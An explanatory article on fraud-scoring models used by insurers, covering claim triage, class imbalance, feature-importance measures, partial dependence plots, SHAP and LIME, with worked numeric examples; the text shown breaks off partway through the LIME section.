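# Feature importance and explanations for insurance fraud classifiers, and whether they make detection decisions trustworthy

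## What does an insurer's fraud model do, and what is there to explain?

Insurance fraud means deliberately deceiving an insurer to obtain money, for instance by inventing a loss, exaggerating a real one or claiming for the same loss from two companies. Many insurers search for it with a fraud classifier, a statistical model that scores each claim or policy by how likely it is to be fraudulent. The model's inputs, called features, are facts such as the amount claimed or the number of days between an accident and its report. Many of these models combine features in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so researchers have developed separate methods to identify which features drive the scores.

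Van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims*, interviewed five experts at four Dutch organisations and found that insurers value explanations of fraud models partly as a way to win the trust of their own staff. Whether the explanations justify that trust depends first on what the model does when a claim is handled.

### The path of a claim

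Suppose a driver reports that someone scraped her parked car, and claims €2,400. Van den Berg and colleagues describe how Dutch non-life insurers process such a claim. The insurer's system first checks automatically for the same claim at other companies and for any history of fraud, partly using a central database that insurers share. The claim then goes either straight to payment or to a claim handler, who processes it by hand. Some insurers use fixed rules to sort claims this way, and others combine rules with a trained model.

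If the claim reaches a handler, he may ask the driver for a photograph or an invoice. If he still has doubts after she responds, he passes the file to a fraud investigator, who decides independently whether the claim is fraudulent and must collect legal evidence either way. The investigator can exchange information with colleagues at other insurers. If the investigator finds fraud, the company refuses the claim and can report it to a warning system that other insurers consult, so the driver's next insurer may see a wrong finding.

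The model comes near the start of this path. The Dutch companies used it mainly for triage, sorting claims by how suspicious they look. The head of anti-fraud at one of them told the interviewers that his department calls it a "fraud risk model" because "the model itself doesn't detect fraud".

American health insurers describe a similar division of labour. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a 2025 staff report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which US state regulators work together, records their answers. Of 84 companies, 54 reported that none of their algorithms acts without human intervention, and another 21 reported that 5% do. The question covered everything from marketing to pricing, and some of the 84 hardly use AI, so the numbers are only indirect evidence about fraud.

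The rule that people decide has an exception that favours the claimant. Of the 76 companies in the survey that sell individual health cover, 29 use, plan or explore AI to fast-track claims that look honest, and 18 of those have it in production. An insurer can therefore pay a low-scoring claim that nobody has read. When a claim scores high, the claimant faces questions and delay before any person has formed a view, even if she is honest and the handler eventually clears her.

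### Scores, thresholds and the rarity of fraud

To build a classifier, an insurer collects past claims, each with its features and a label, fraudulent or not, that usually comes from an earlier investigation. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until the known frauds tend to score high and the other claims low. The trained model is a function f that turns a new claim's features x into a score f(x), commonly between 0 and 1. The insurer picks a threshold t and flags every claim with f(x) ≥ t for a person to check.

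The data don't determine the threshold t, and a company with more investigators can set it lower. A score of 0.8 may not mean that four in five such claims are fraudulent, because data scientists often raise the share of frauds in the training sample, which pushes the scores up. Some insurers avoid this false precision by showing the handler only a grade of high, medium or low.

Fraud is rare among claims, a condition known as class imbalance, which strongly affects how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent. In a hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent. A model that flags nothing would be right 99% of the time but catch no fraud. A model that catches 80 of the frauds but also flags 5% of the honest claims produces 495 false positives. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 80/575, or about 14%. With a higher threshold for flagging, it might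 catch only 50 frauds and flag 1% of the honest claims. Precision would then rise to 50/149, or about 34%, but the model would miss half the fraud.

In the example, 14% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 1% of claims picked at random. The chief analytics officer in the Dutch interviews expected a model to make manual checks about four times as efficient. But six out of seven flagged claims are still from honest people, so the explanation that comes with a flag will usually describe why the model flagged an honest claim.

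Insurers tend to publicise the fraud they catch. Hughes (2026) reported in *How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud* that Zurich has detected about 20% more fraud in its motor and casualty operations since it deployed the analytics platform Quantexa. Such a gain can come from ranking claims better or from checking more of them, and we would need the number of false positives to tell which.

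### The models in use

The oldest tool is the business rule, written by hand, which might refer for investigation any claim above a certain amount that arrives within a month of the policy's start. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, replaces this yes-or-no rule with a weighted sum, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, where each x is a feature and each b is a weight learned in training. It then converts z into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weight b₁ shows how far the first feature pushes the score, and in which direction.

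Random forests and gradient boosting both start from the decision tree, a branching series of questions about a claim. A random forest trains hundreds of trees, each on a random sample of the claims and with a random choice of features at each branch, and averages their answers. Gradient boosting builds the trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones; XGBoost is a widely used version. A person can follow one tree but not several hundred at once. According to van den Berg and colleagues, Dutch firms added SHAP and LIME because it was difficult to reason through a single claim. SHAP divides a score among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory, and LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one claim.

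The Dutch companies had kept deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, out of production. A student at one of them had tried neural networks on fraud, but the staff could not understand why the model selected certain features, and the company never applied it. US health insurers have been less cautious. When NAIC staff asked which techniques companies use to detect fraud in individual cover, ensembles, which include random forests and gradient boosting, had the most mentions of any named technique, with seven. Neural networks had five, and deep learning and large language models had three each.

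Some insurers do not know what type of fraud model they use. One respondent listed its model as "unknown", supplied through the vendor Shift. Another wrote that it did not have the exact types of model that its vendor, Healthcare Fraud Shield, uses. Such insurers depend on their vendors for any explanation of how the model produced a score.

### How many insurers use them

Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, the regulators' summary of the same survey, reported that 92% of the 93 health insurers use, plan to use or plan to explore AI. He gave figures from separate surveys of 88% for car insurers, 70% for home insurers and 58% for life insurers. The surveys defined AI differently. Those for health and life insurers counted generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, but those for car and home insurers did not.

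The numbers are smaller for fraud. Half of the companies that sell individual health cover (38 of 76) use, plan to use or are exploring AI to detect suspect claims and refer them to a person, but only 22 (29%) have it in production. Slightly more, 27, have systems in production that look for fraud by doctors and other medical providers. An earlier survey of 194 US home insurers put AI for fraud detection at 42%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC: 70% of homeowner insurers are using AI, or are interested*.

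European figures are less directly relevant. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that 86% of British financial firms have adopted AI. The share was 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Both figures cover banks and other firms as well as insurers. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers use generative AI, mostly as a proof of concept. Generative systems produce text or images, so their spread is a poor guide to the use of models that score claims.

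There is less evidence on explanation tools, and it includes no count of how many insurers use them. The Dutch interviewees mentioned SHAP and LIME by name. Humphreys describes a five-part process that US health insurers use to monitor drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions diverge from its training data. One part is a review of SHAP values. This suggests that the people who maintain models use SHAP, but it doesn't show that anyone who handles claims sees its output.

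### Kinds of explanation, and who wants them

A global explanation describes what matters to the model across all claims, such as a ranking of features with the claimed amount at the top. A local explanation describes how the model arrived at the score for one claim. For example, the claim from the driver with the scraped car scored 0.81, and her late report contributed 0.2 of that. A number that credits part of a score to one feature, like this 0.2, is called an attribution. Global and local explanations can differ, because a feature that hardly matters over a year's claims may still decide the score of her claim.

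An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a logistic regression with a handful of features, is simple enough to read directly, and its rules or weights serve as both global and local explanations. A forest of several hundred trees is too complex to read this way, so data scientists use a separate method, such as SHAP or LIME, to explain the trained model's output. These post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the model because they are not part of it.

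Whether an explanation is good depends on who receives it. A data scientist wants to find faults, such as a feature that carries far more weight than it should, and can read a chart of attributions. Senior managers sign off on the model and answer for it, and an actuary told van den Berg and colleagues that this is why managers tend to prefer less complex models.

A claim handler needs to know where to look first and what to tell a customer who asks why the insurer wants another document. Charts of SHAP and LIME output confused many claim handlers, so data scientists at one company translate the output into three to five lines of plain language, such as a note that an address already appears in another claim. An investigator has to build a case on evidence, and the model's score is not evidence, so the most useful explanations give him leads he can check outside the model. To avoid steering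 their investigators, some Dutch insurers give them no detailed reasons.

The driver wants to know why her payment is late or refused, and what she could say to change the outcome. Her interest conflicts with the insurer's, because a full list of features that would help her contest a mistake would also help a fraudster avoid the next flag. Telling a suspect about an open investigation can also spoil it.

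Supervisors look beyond individual claims to how the insurer controls its models. US regulators have been developing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to assess how insurers use and govern AI, and twelve states were piloting it in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. In Europe, EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) sets out for national supervisors what existing insurance law requires of AI systems, in proportion to their risks.

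### Four meanings of "trustworthy"

People can mean different things when they call an explained decision trustworthy, because explanations have so many audiences. Suppose the explanation of the driver's 0.81 score lists two features, her late report and the recent start of her policy.

One meaning is that the explanation describes the model correctly, which researchers call faithfulness. If the model actually gave her a high score because of her postcode, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds.

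An explanation can accurately describe how the model reached its decision even if the model is wrong about the claim. For example, the model may flag a claim because the driver reported it late, but she may have been abroad when the incident happened. The explanation would then accurately describe how the model produced a false positive.

People may also mean that the handler and the investigator decide better with the explanation than without it, catching more fraud or clearing honest claimants sooner. Testing this requires comparing their decisions with and without the explanation. Inspecting the model isn't enough, because even a faithful explanation might distract them or make them too sure of a wrong score.

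Finally, the insurer may be able to justify the decision to the claimant with reasons that are lawful, relevant to her case and open to challenge. For example, she can respond to evidence that her invoice also appears in a stranger's claim. But she has nothing to rebut if the reason is that people who report late are more often fraudsters, because even if this is true and the model relies on it, it is a fact about other people.

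## How is a feature's importance to the whole model measured?

A fraud team that wants to know what drives its model usually gets a ranking of features. Two methods can rank the same model's features differently because they measure different kinds of importance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines each kind by what would have to be true for a feature to have none of it. For example, reporting delay could be unimportant because late and prompt claims are equally likely to be fraudulent, because delay adds nothing to what the other features reveal about fraud, or because the model's score never changes with it. Delay could also be unimportant as a cause, if making people report sooner would not change how often they commit fraud.

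### Correlation in the claims data

The simplest analysis uses only past claims and their labels, without a model. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims, of which 600 are fraudulent. Claimants reported 1,000 of the 10,000 claims late, and 120 of those late claims are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| On time | 480 | 8,520 | 9,000 |

The fraud rate is 12% for late reports and 5.3% for the rest, so a late claim is more than twice as likely to be fraudulent.

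Analysts often summarise such a link with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no association of the kind it measures. For two yes-or-no variables, it is called phi. If a, b, c and d are the four inner cells of the table, read row by row, the formula in Weisstein's *Phi Coefficient* is φ = (ad − bc)/√((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)). Here φ is 600,000 divided by about 7.1 million, or 0.08. An analyst who dropped every feature with a correlation below 0.1 would therefore drop late reporting.

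Phi is so small because it depends on the difference between the two fraud rates, not on their ratio. Phi equals that difference (0.067) times the standard deviation of the feature (0.30), divided by the standard deviation of the label (0.24). When fraud is rare, both rates are usually close to zero and can't differ by much. If the same insurer had only 60 frauds, 12 of them reported late, a late claim would still be 2.25 times as likely to be fraudulent as a prompt one, but phi would fall to 0.03.

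Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) show in *Measuring Dependence between Events* that phi also generally can't reach 1 when one event is more common than the other, even if the two are as closely linked as their frequencies allow. If all 600 fraudsters had reported late, phi would still be only 0.76. In their example, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 1% of vaccinated patients and 12% of unvaccinated patients died. Phi is 0.23 there, while Yule's Q, an alternative they recommend, is 0.86.

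However, changing the coefficient doesn't settle how strongly late reporting is associated with fraud. Yule's Q, which is (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), is 0.42. Cole's coefficient, which Pohle and colleagues also recommend, divides the association by the largest value that the totals allow, and is only 0.11. Late claims carry more than twice the fraud risk of on-time claims, but fraudsters reported 80% of their claims on time. When the outcome is rare, the rates themselves are clearer than a coefficient.

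Another weakness of correlation is that it compares only one feature at a time with the label. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give an extreme case that amounts to tossing two coins and recording whether they differ. Neither coin is correlated with the result, but the two together predict it perfectly. Statisticians call this an interaction. A milder example in insurance would be a late report that is harmless on an old policy but suspicious on one that began last month.

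### Gain importance in tree models

Decision trees can capture interactions because each question applies only to the claims that earlier questions sent to that branch. The training algorithm picks the question that best separates fraudulent from honest claims, often using Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group where p is the share of fraudulent claims. Gini impurity is zero when the group contains only one kind of claim and highest when half the claims are fraudulent.

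Gain importance, called Gini importance when it uses Gini impurity, measures how much a feature's splits reduce impurity. For each split, the algorithm takes the impurity of the original group and subtracts the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by size. It then multiplies this reduction by the share of all claims that reached the split. A feature's importance is the sum of these results over all splits that use it, averaged over the trees.

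For instance, all 10,000 claims together have an impurity of 0.1128. If a tree first splits them by late reporting, the two groups have impurities of 0.2112 and 0.1010, with a weighted average of 0.1120. Late reporting's importance is the reduction, 0.0008. Suppose the tree then splits the 1,000 late claims by policy age, giving 80 frauds among 200 new policies and 40 among 800 older ones. Impurity in that branch falls by 0.0392, from 0.2112 to 0.1720. Only a tenth of all claims reach this split, so policy age's importance is a tenth of that reduction, or 0.0039. Policy age therefore has 83% of the total importance and late reporting 17%, although the tree used policy age only for claims reported late.

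Gain importance takes little extra computation, since the algorithm calculates these reductions anyway. Zhou and Hooker (2019) note in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* that it is the default for almost every tree-based model in Python. It shows which features the algorithm used to sort the training claims, but it is a poor guide to which features help with new claims, because a feature can help sort the training claims by chance.

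A feature with many distinct values is more likely to separate the frauds well by luck, because it allows more possible splits. A yes-or-no feature allows one split, while a claimed amount with a thousand different values allows 999. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed this effect in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using five features unrelated to the outcome. Gain importance was strongly biased towards the continuous feature and those with many categories.

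Zhou and Hooker repeated the test with 1,000 cases and a coin-flip outcome. All five useless features received positive importance, and among the categorical ones the score rose with the number of categories. When they then linked the two-valued feature to the outcome, the forests typically ranked it first only once its correlation with the outcome exceeded about 0.2. The late reports in the example have a correlation of 0.08, although noise would affect the scores less for an insurer with more claims.

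This matters in insurance because the data mix postcodes and amounts, which take thousands of values, with simple facts such as whether there is a police report. To correct for it, Zhou and Hooker also use claims the tree did not train on when they compute the gain, which brings the expected score of a useless feature to zero. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, describe another correction that is almost as fast to compute as the ordinary measure.

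### Permutation importance

Permutation importance works for any model, because it needs only the model's scores. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001. The analyst first measures the trained model's performance on claims with known labels, then shuffles one feature's values among the claims. The driver with the scraped car might receive another claimant's one-day delay, while everything else about her claim, including its label, stays the same. The model scores the altered claims, and the drop in performance is the feature's importance.

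The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so analysts shuffle several times and average the results. *Permutation feature importance*, part of the guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, defines importance as i = s − (s₁ + … + s_K)/K, where s is the model's original performance and s₁ to s_K are its performance after each of K shuffles. Suppose performance is measured by the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The model's original AUC is 0.85, and five shuffles of the reporting delay give 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. The average is 0.80, so the delay's importance is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05.

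Some analysts report a ratio instead. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the model's error after shuffling by its error before, and call the result model reliance. A value of 1 means the error does not change, and 2 means it doubles.

Shuffling a feature also destroys its interactions with other features. A model that predicts the coin result perfectly drops from 100% accuracy to 50% when either coin's values are shuffled, so each coin has an importance of 50 percentage points. These add up to 100 points, twice the model's gain over guessing, so permutation importances can't be read as shares of a whole. They are also hard to interpret when features depend on each other, because shuffling can create impossible cases. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives the example of shuffling pregnancy status, which produces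 records of pregnant men.

The meaning of permutation importance also depends on which claims are used to compute it. According to *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues, 2022), a survey written for insurers, it measures how much the model relies on a feature when computed on the training data, and how much the feature contributes to performance on new cases when computed on claims held back from training.

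An example from the same library, scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, shows the difference. It adds a column of random numbers to data on *Titanic* passengers and trains a random forest to predict who survived. The forest was right about every passenger in the training data but only 81% of the held-back passengers, so it had memorised some noise. Gain importance ranked the random numbers among the most important features. Their permutation importance was near zero on the held-back passengers but much higher on the training passengers. Requiring at least 20 passengers in each final group of a tree stopped the forest from memorising individuals, and the importance of the random column fell.

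Permutation importance measures how much one model relies on a feature. Fisher and colleagues point out that several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features, and propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict well. If an insurer's model doesn't use late reporting, another model with the same accuracy may still depend on it.

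### Drop-column importance

An insurer can test whether it needs a feature at all by removing the column, retraining the model and comparing the two models on held-back claims. The difference in performance is the drop-column importance, also called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance. Suppose the AUC is 0.85 with the reporting delay and 0.84 after retraining without it. Drop-column importance is then 0.01, although permutation importance was 0.05. It is lower because the retrained model has learned to get most of the same information from other features, such as the date on the repair invoice, while permutation shuffles the feature without retraining the model.

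Both numbers are correct. If a software fault scrambled the delays, the model's performance would fall by 0.05 until the insurer retrained it. If the insurer stopped asking customers for the date of the accident, performance would fall by 0.01 once the model was retrained without the delays. Ewald and colleagues compare the second case to a doctor who wants to know whether a blood test is strictly necessary, given all the other tests. An insurer faces the same question when a feature is expensive to collect or intrudes on customers' privacy.

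Retraining the model without each feature in turn takes a lot of computing time, since a model with 50 features must be trained 50 more times. Training also involves chance, so a difference in the model's score as small as 0.01 may disappear when the analyst retrains with another random seed.

### Choice of performance measure

Permutation and drop-column importance both depend on which performance measure the analyst chooses. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of claims that the model classifies correctly, but when fraud is rare, a model that flags nothing also has high accuracy. Almalki and Masud (2025), in *Financial Fraud Detection Using Explainable AI and Stacking Ensemble Methods*, report 99% accuracy for a payment fraud model, on data where flagging nothing would give 96.5%.

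Importance based on accuracy has the same problem. Suppose a model gives none of the 10,000 example claims a score above 0.5, the usual cut-off for calculating accuracy. It classifies every claim as honest and is right 94% of the time. If no score rises above 0.5 when each feature is shuffled in turn, accuracy stays at 94% and every feature has an importance of zero, even if the model ranks the claims well.

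Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, found the same weakness in less extreme cases. When one class is rare, shuffling a feature seldom makes the forest mistake an ordinary case for a rare one, and the forest already misclassifies most of the rare cases, so the error rate barely changes. They simulated data with 15 useful features and 50 useless ones. With 500 cases, 1% of them rare, importance based on the error rate separated useful from useless features no better than chance. Importance based on AUC still separated them to some extent.

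The gap is partly due to the small amount of data, since 1% of 500 cases is only five. With 1,000 cases, both versions worked almost as well when the smaller class made up 10% of the data as when the classes were equal. An insurer with hundreds of known frauds has less of this problem, but may still overlook features with weak effects.

AUC also has a drawback, because it gives equal weight to the whole ranking, while investigators see only the top. The ROC curve plots the share of frauds caught against the share of honest claims flagged. The model described earlier looks excellent on that plot because it catches 80% of the frauds and flags just 5% of the honest claims, yet its precision is only 14%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead in this way. A precision-recall plot shows precision against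 recall, the share of frauds caught. A model that guesses at random has an area of about 0.5 under the ROC curve however rare fraud is, but its area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the fraud rate.

The two areas can rank features in opposite orders. For example, a model might rank 100 claims, two of them fraudulent, and place the frauds 1st and 20th. A standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve is the average of the precision at each fraud's rank, which here is (1/1 + 2/20)/2 = 0.55. The table shows what might happen after shuffling each of two features, if no score ever reaches the cut-off used to calculate accuracy.

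| | Places of the frauds | Accuracy | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shuffling | 1st, 20th | 98% | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| After shuffling the claimed amount | 1st, 60th | 98% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| After shuffling "invoice seen before" | 5th, 20th | 98% | 0.89 | 0.15 |

The claimed amount is about ten times as important as the repeated invoice when importance is measured by the area under the ROC curve, but the repeated invoice is about twelve times as important as the amount under the precision-recall curve. Neither feature matters when importance is measured by accuracy. An insurer that can investigate only three claims would catch one fraud with the invoice feature and none without it, while the claimed amount would not change the number caught. Its analysts should therefore measure importance by precision and recall, or by the number of frauds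 among the claims that investigators have time to check.

### Partial dependence and the direction of an effect

None of these importance measures shows whether the fraud score rises or falls as a feature's value increases. If the reporting delay has a permutation importance of 0.05, the model may give higher scores to claims reported late, to claims reported early or to both extremes. Rankings by average SHAP value don't show direction either, because they usually average absolute values. Ewald and colleagues distinguish feature importance, a feature's influence on performance, from feature effects, how the prediction changes with the feature's value.

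The standard tool for showing a feature's effect is the partial dependence plot. To draw one for the reporting delay, the analyst sets the delay to one day in every claim, leaves all other features as they are, and averages the model's scores. The analyst then repeats this for other delays and plots the averages. The height of the curve at a value v is PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, rᵢ), where f is the model's score, rᵢ stands for the other features of claim i, and n is the number of claims. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so the curve describes the model's behavior but not its accuracy. A feature can have a steep curve but no importance on held-back claims if the model has learned a pattern that was only noise.

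Because the curve is an average, it can hide interactions. Suppose four claims, two on new policies and two on old ones, all score 0.10 with a delay of one day. With a delay of 30 days, the claims on new policies score 0.50 and the others stay at 0.10. The partial dependence curve rises from 0.10 to 0.30, although none of the four scores changes that way. Individual conditional expectation curves solve this by showing one line per claim, here two steep lines and two flat ones. Wu, Buyya and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset*, apply both kinds of plot, among other methods, to 10,000 car insurance records.

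Delcaillau and colleagues simulated an outcome that rises steeply with one feature when a second feature is positive, and falls just as steeply when the second is negative. The partial dependence curve for the first feature came out almost flat, although the feature matters a great deal. The rising and falling halves cancel out in the average, and individual curves would have shown both. Delcaillau and colleagues attribute the flat curve to correlation between the features, but they had drawn the features independently.

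Unlike an individual curve, a global ranking doesn't show how a feature affects any single claim. Suppose ten of the 10,000 claims ask for payment to a bank account that the insurer knows from an earlier fraud. Shuffling that feature changes at most 20 claims, so the overall AUC barely changes and the feature ranks near the bottom, even though it may be the main reason the model flagged those ten claims.

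## How is the score of a single claim explained?

Dividing the score of one claim among its features is easy when the model is a weighted sum. Suppose each day of delay adds 0.01 to the score, a customer waited 30 days to report a loss, and the average customer waits five. The delay then contributes 0.01 × (30 − 5) = 0.25 points to the difference between the claim's score and the average score. Random forests and boosted trees have no fixed weights, because the effect of a delay can depend on the other features.

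A small example is enough to compare the main methods. A customer reports the theft of his bicycle three weeks late, without a police report. The insurer's model uses only these two warning signs, and the insurer flags claims that score 0.30 or more.

| | Police report | No police report |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Reported late | 0.12 | 0.40 |

His claim scores 0.40. Late reporting alone adds 0.10 to the score and a missing police report alone adds 0.08, but together they add 0.38. The extra 0.20 comes from the interaction between them.

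### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the features as the players and the rise in the score as the winnings. It starts from a reference, here a claim with neither warning sign, and adds the customer's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the score when it is added. That change depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all orders.

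| Order | Credit to late report | Credit to missing police report |
|---|---|---|
| Late report first | 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28 |
| Missing police report first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The two credits sum to 0.38, the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.40. For any number of features M, the credit to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

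The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have entered. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, which is always 1/2 when there are two features. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins S.

Delcaillau and colleagues list four conditions, or axioms, for the credits. Shapley proved that only this formula meets all four. The credits must add up to the whole difference. Two features that change the score by the same amount in every set must get equal credit. A feature that never changes the score must get none. If two models are added together, their credits must add up too, which is why an analyst can explain a forest by averaging the explanations of its trees.

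Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's credit not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before in every combination. Both proofs take the function v as given, but analysts can define v in several ways. The formula also ensures only that credit is divided fairly among features, so a customer's score can be fairly divided and still be wrong.

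In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) tested whether the Shapley rule matches intuition. They showed 34 people a small decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a patient's risk of disease from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is what the Shapley rule gives.

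Equal splitting can hide interactions, however. In the bicycle claim, each sign gets its own effect plus half of the interaction: 0.10 + 0.10 for the late report and 0.08 + 0.10 for the missing police report. Someone who sees only 0.20 and 0.18 can't tell that the signs matter mainly in combination. A different model might score 0.22 for a late report alone, 0.20 for a missing police report alone and 0.40 for both. That model has no interaction, yet its attributions are the same. If the customer finds his police report, his score falls to 0.12 in the original model but only to 0.22 in the other.

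Lundberg and colleagues therefore proposed SHAP interaction values, which give each pair of features its own value. For the bicycle claim, the values are 0.10 for the late report, 0.08 for the missing police report and 0.20 for the pair. But a model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs, too many to show a claim handler.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Boosted models such as XGBoost usually add up the outputs of their trees to get a number z, then convert z into a score as logistic regression does. SHAP software often explains z rather than the score. On the z scale, the customer's attributions are 1.85 and 1.64, and the interaction is only −0.11. A handler who reads bars showing these values as percentage points will misunderstand them.

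### What the claim is compared with

Attributions explain the difference between a claim's score and a reference score, so they change with the reference. If the reference is a claim that was also reported late but has a police report, and its score is 0.12, late reporting contributes nothing and the missing police report accounts for the whole difference of 0.28.

Analysts usually compare a claim with a background data set of claims, often sampled from the training data. Suppose 10% of the background claims are late and 20% lack a police report, and the two signs are independent. The average score is then 0.05. Among late claims it is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.176, and among claims without a police report it is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13. Averaging over the two orders gives a contribution of 0.198 for the late report and 0.152 for the missing police report. The late report now contributes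 clearly more because it is the rarer sign in the background data.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) explained one fraudulent card payment twice, first against a background of only normal payments and then against one of only fraudulent payments. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for a logistic regression and a single decision tree, while they changed more for random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. One payment is weak evidence, but the last three are also the models that most need a post-hoc explanation.

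When features are correlated, the analyst also has to decide how to fill in the features that haven't entered yet. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two common ways to do this. The interventional version takes the missing values from background claims, whatever the known features are. The conditional version uses only values consistent with the known features. The two give the same result only when the features are independent.

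For example, suppose a model gives late claims a score of 0.12 and all others 0.02, and 10% of claims are late, so the average score is 0.03. Late claims always come with a late invoice, and other claims never do, but the model doesn't use the invoice date. A late claim scores 0.09 above average, and the interventional version attributes all of that difference to the reporting delay. The conditional version attributes 0.045 each to the delay and the invoice date, because they are equally informative about the score. An analyst who wants to know what the model computes should therefore use the interventional version, although it may run the model on combinations of features that never occur.

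### TreeSHAP and global rankings

A model with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of features, more than a thousand trillion, which is too many to calculate the Shapley formula directly. General-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the result from a sample of sets. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, calculates it exactly for tree models by going through each tree once. At each branch, it records the proportion of sets that would lead there, separately for each set size, because the formula weights sets by size.

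This reduces the computing time from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves (final groups) in a tree, D the maximum depth and M the number of features. The time no longer doubles with each extra feature. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. Psychoula and colleagues used a version of SHAP that works for any model, and needed two minutes to explain one payment scored by gradient boosting, with 600 background payments. The models and computers differed, but a gap this large would matter to an insurer with thousands of claims a day.

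By default, TreeSHAP fills in missing features using the number of training claims that went down each branch. Another variant uses a background data set and takes longer to run as that data set grows, according to *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021). *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes two later, faster programs, one of which, GPUTreeShap, spreads the work over a graphics processor.

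Because TreeSHAP is fast, an analyst can explain every claim in a portfolio and combine the results. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value. Absolute values keep positive and negative credits from cancelling out, but the average hides rare effects. Suppose the known bank account adds 0.60 to the scores of the ten claims that use it and hardly affects the other 9,990. Its average is then about 0.0006, so it ranks far below a feature that moves every score by 0.02.

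Lundberg and colleagues make such cases visible by plotting one dot per case instead of a single bar. The ten claims would appear as ten dots far to the right. In their data on the mortality of 14,407 Americans, many medical tests had similarly long tails, meaning they mattered little on average but a great deal for a few people.

A SHAP ranking also differs from permutation importance because it doesn't use the labels. It ranks features by how much they move the scores, even if they make the scores less accurate. Lundberg and colleagues also apply SHAP to the model's error, which does depend on the labels. In a simulation with hospital data, they swapped the identifiers of two operating rooms partway through. The fault wasn't noticeable in the overall error, but the part of the error that SHAP attributed to one of the rooms changed abruptly. An insurer could look for a broken data field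 in the same way.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software fits a simple model around a claim in tabular data.

The software divides each numerical feature into four bins that hold equal numbers of training claims, so a delay of 21 days might become "more than 14 days". It then generates 5,000 artificial claims by picking a random bin for each feature and drawing a value within it, and the model scores each of these claims.

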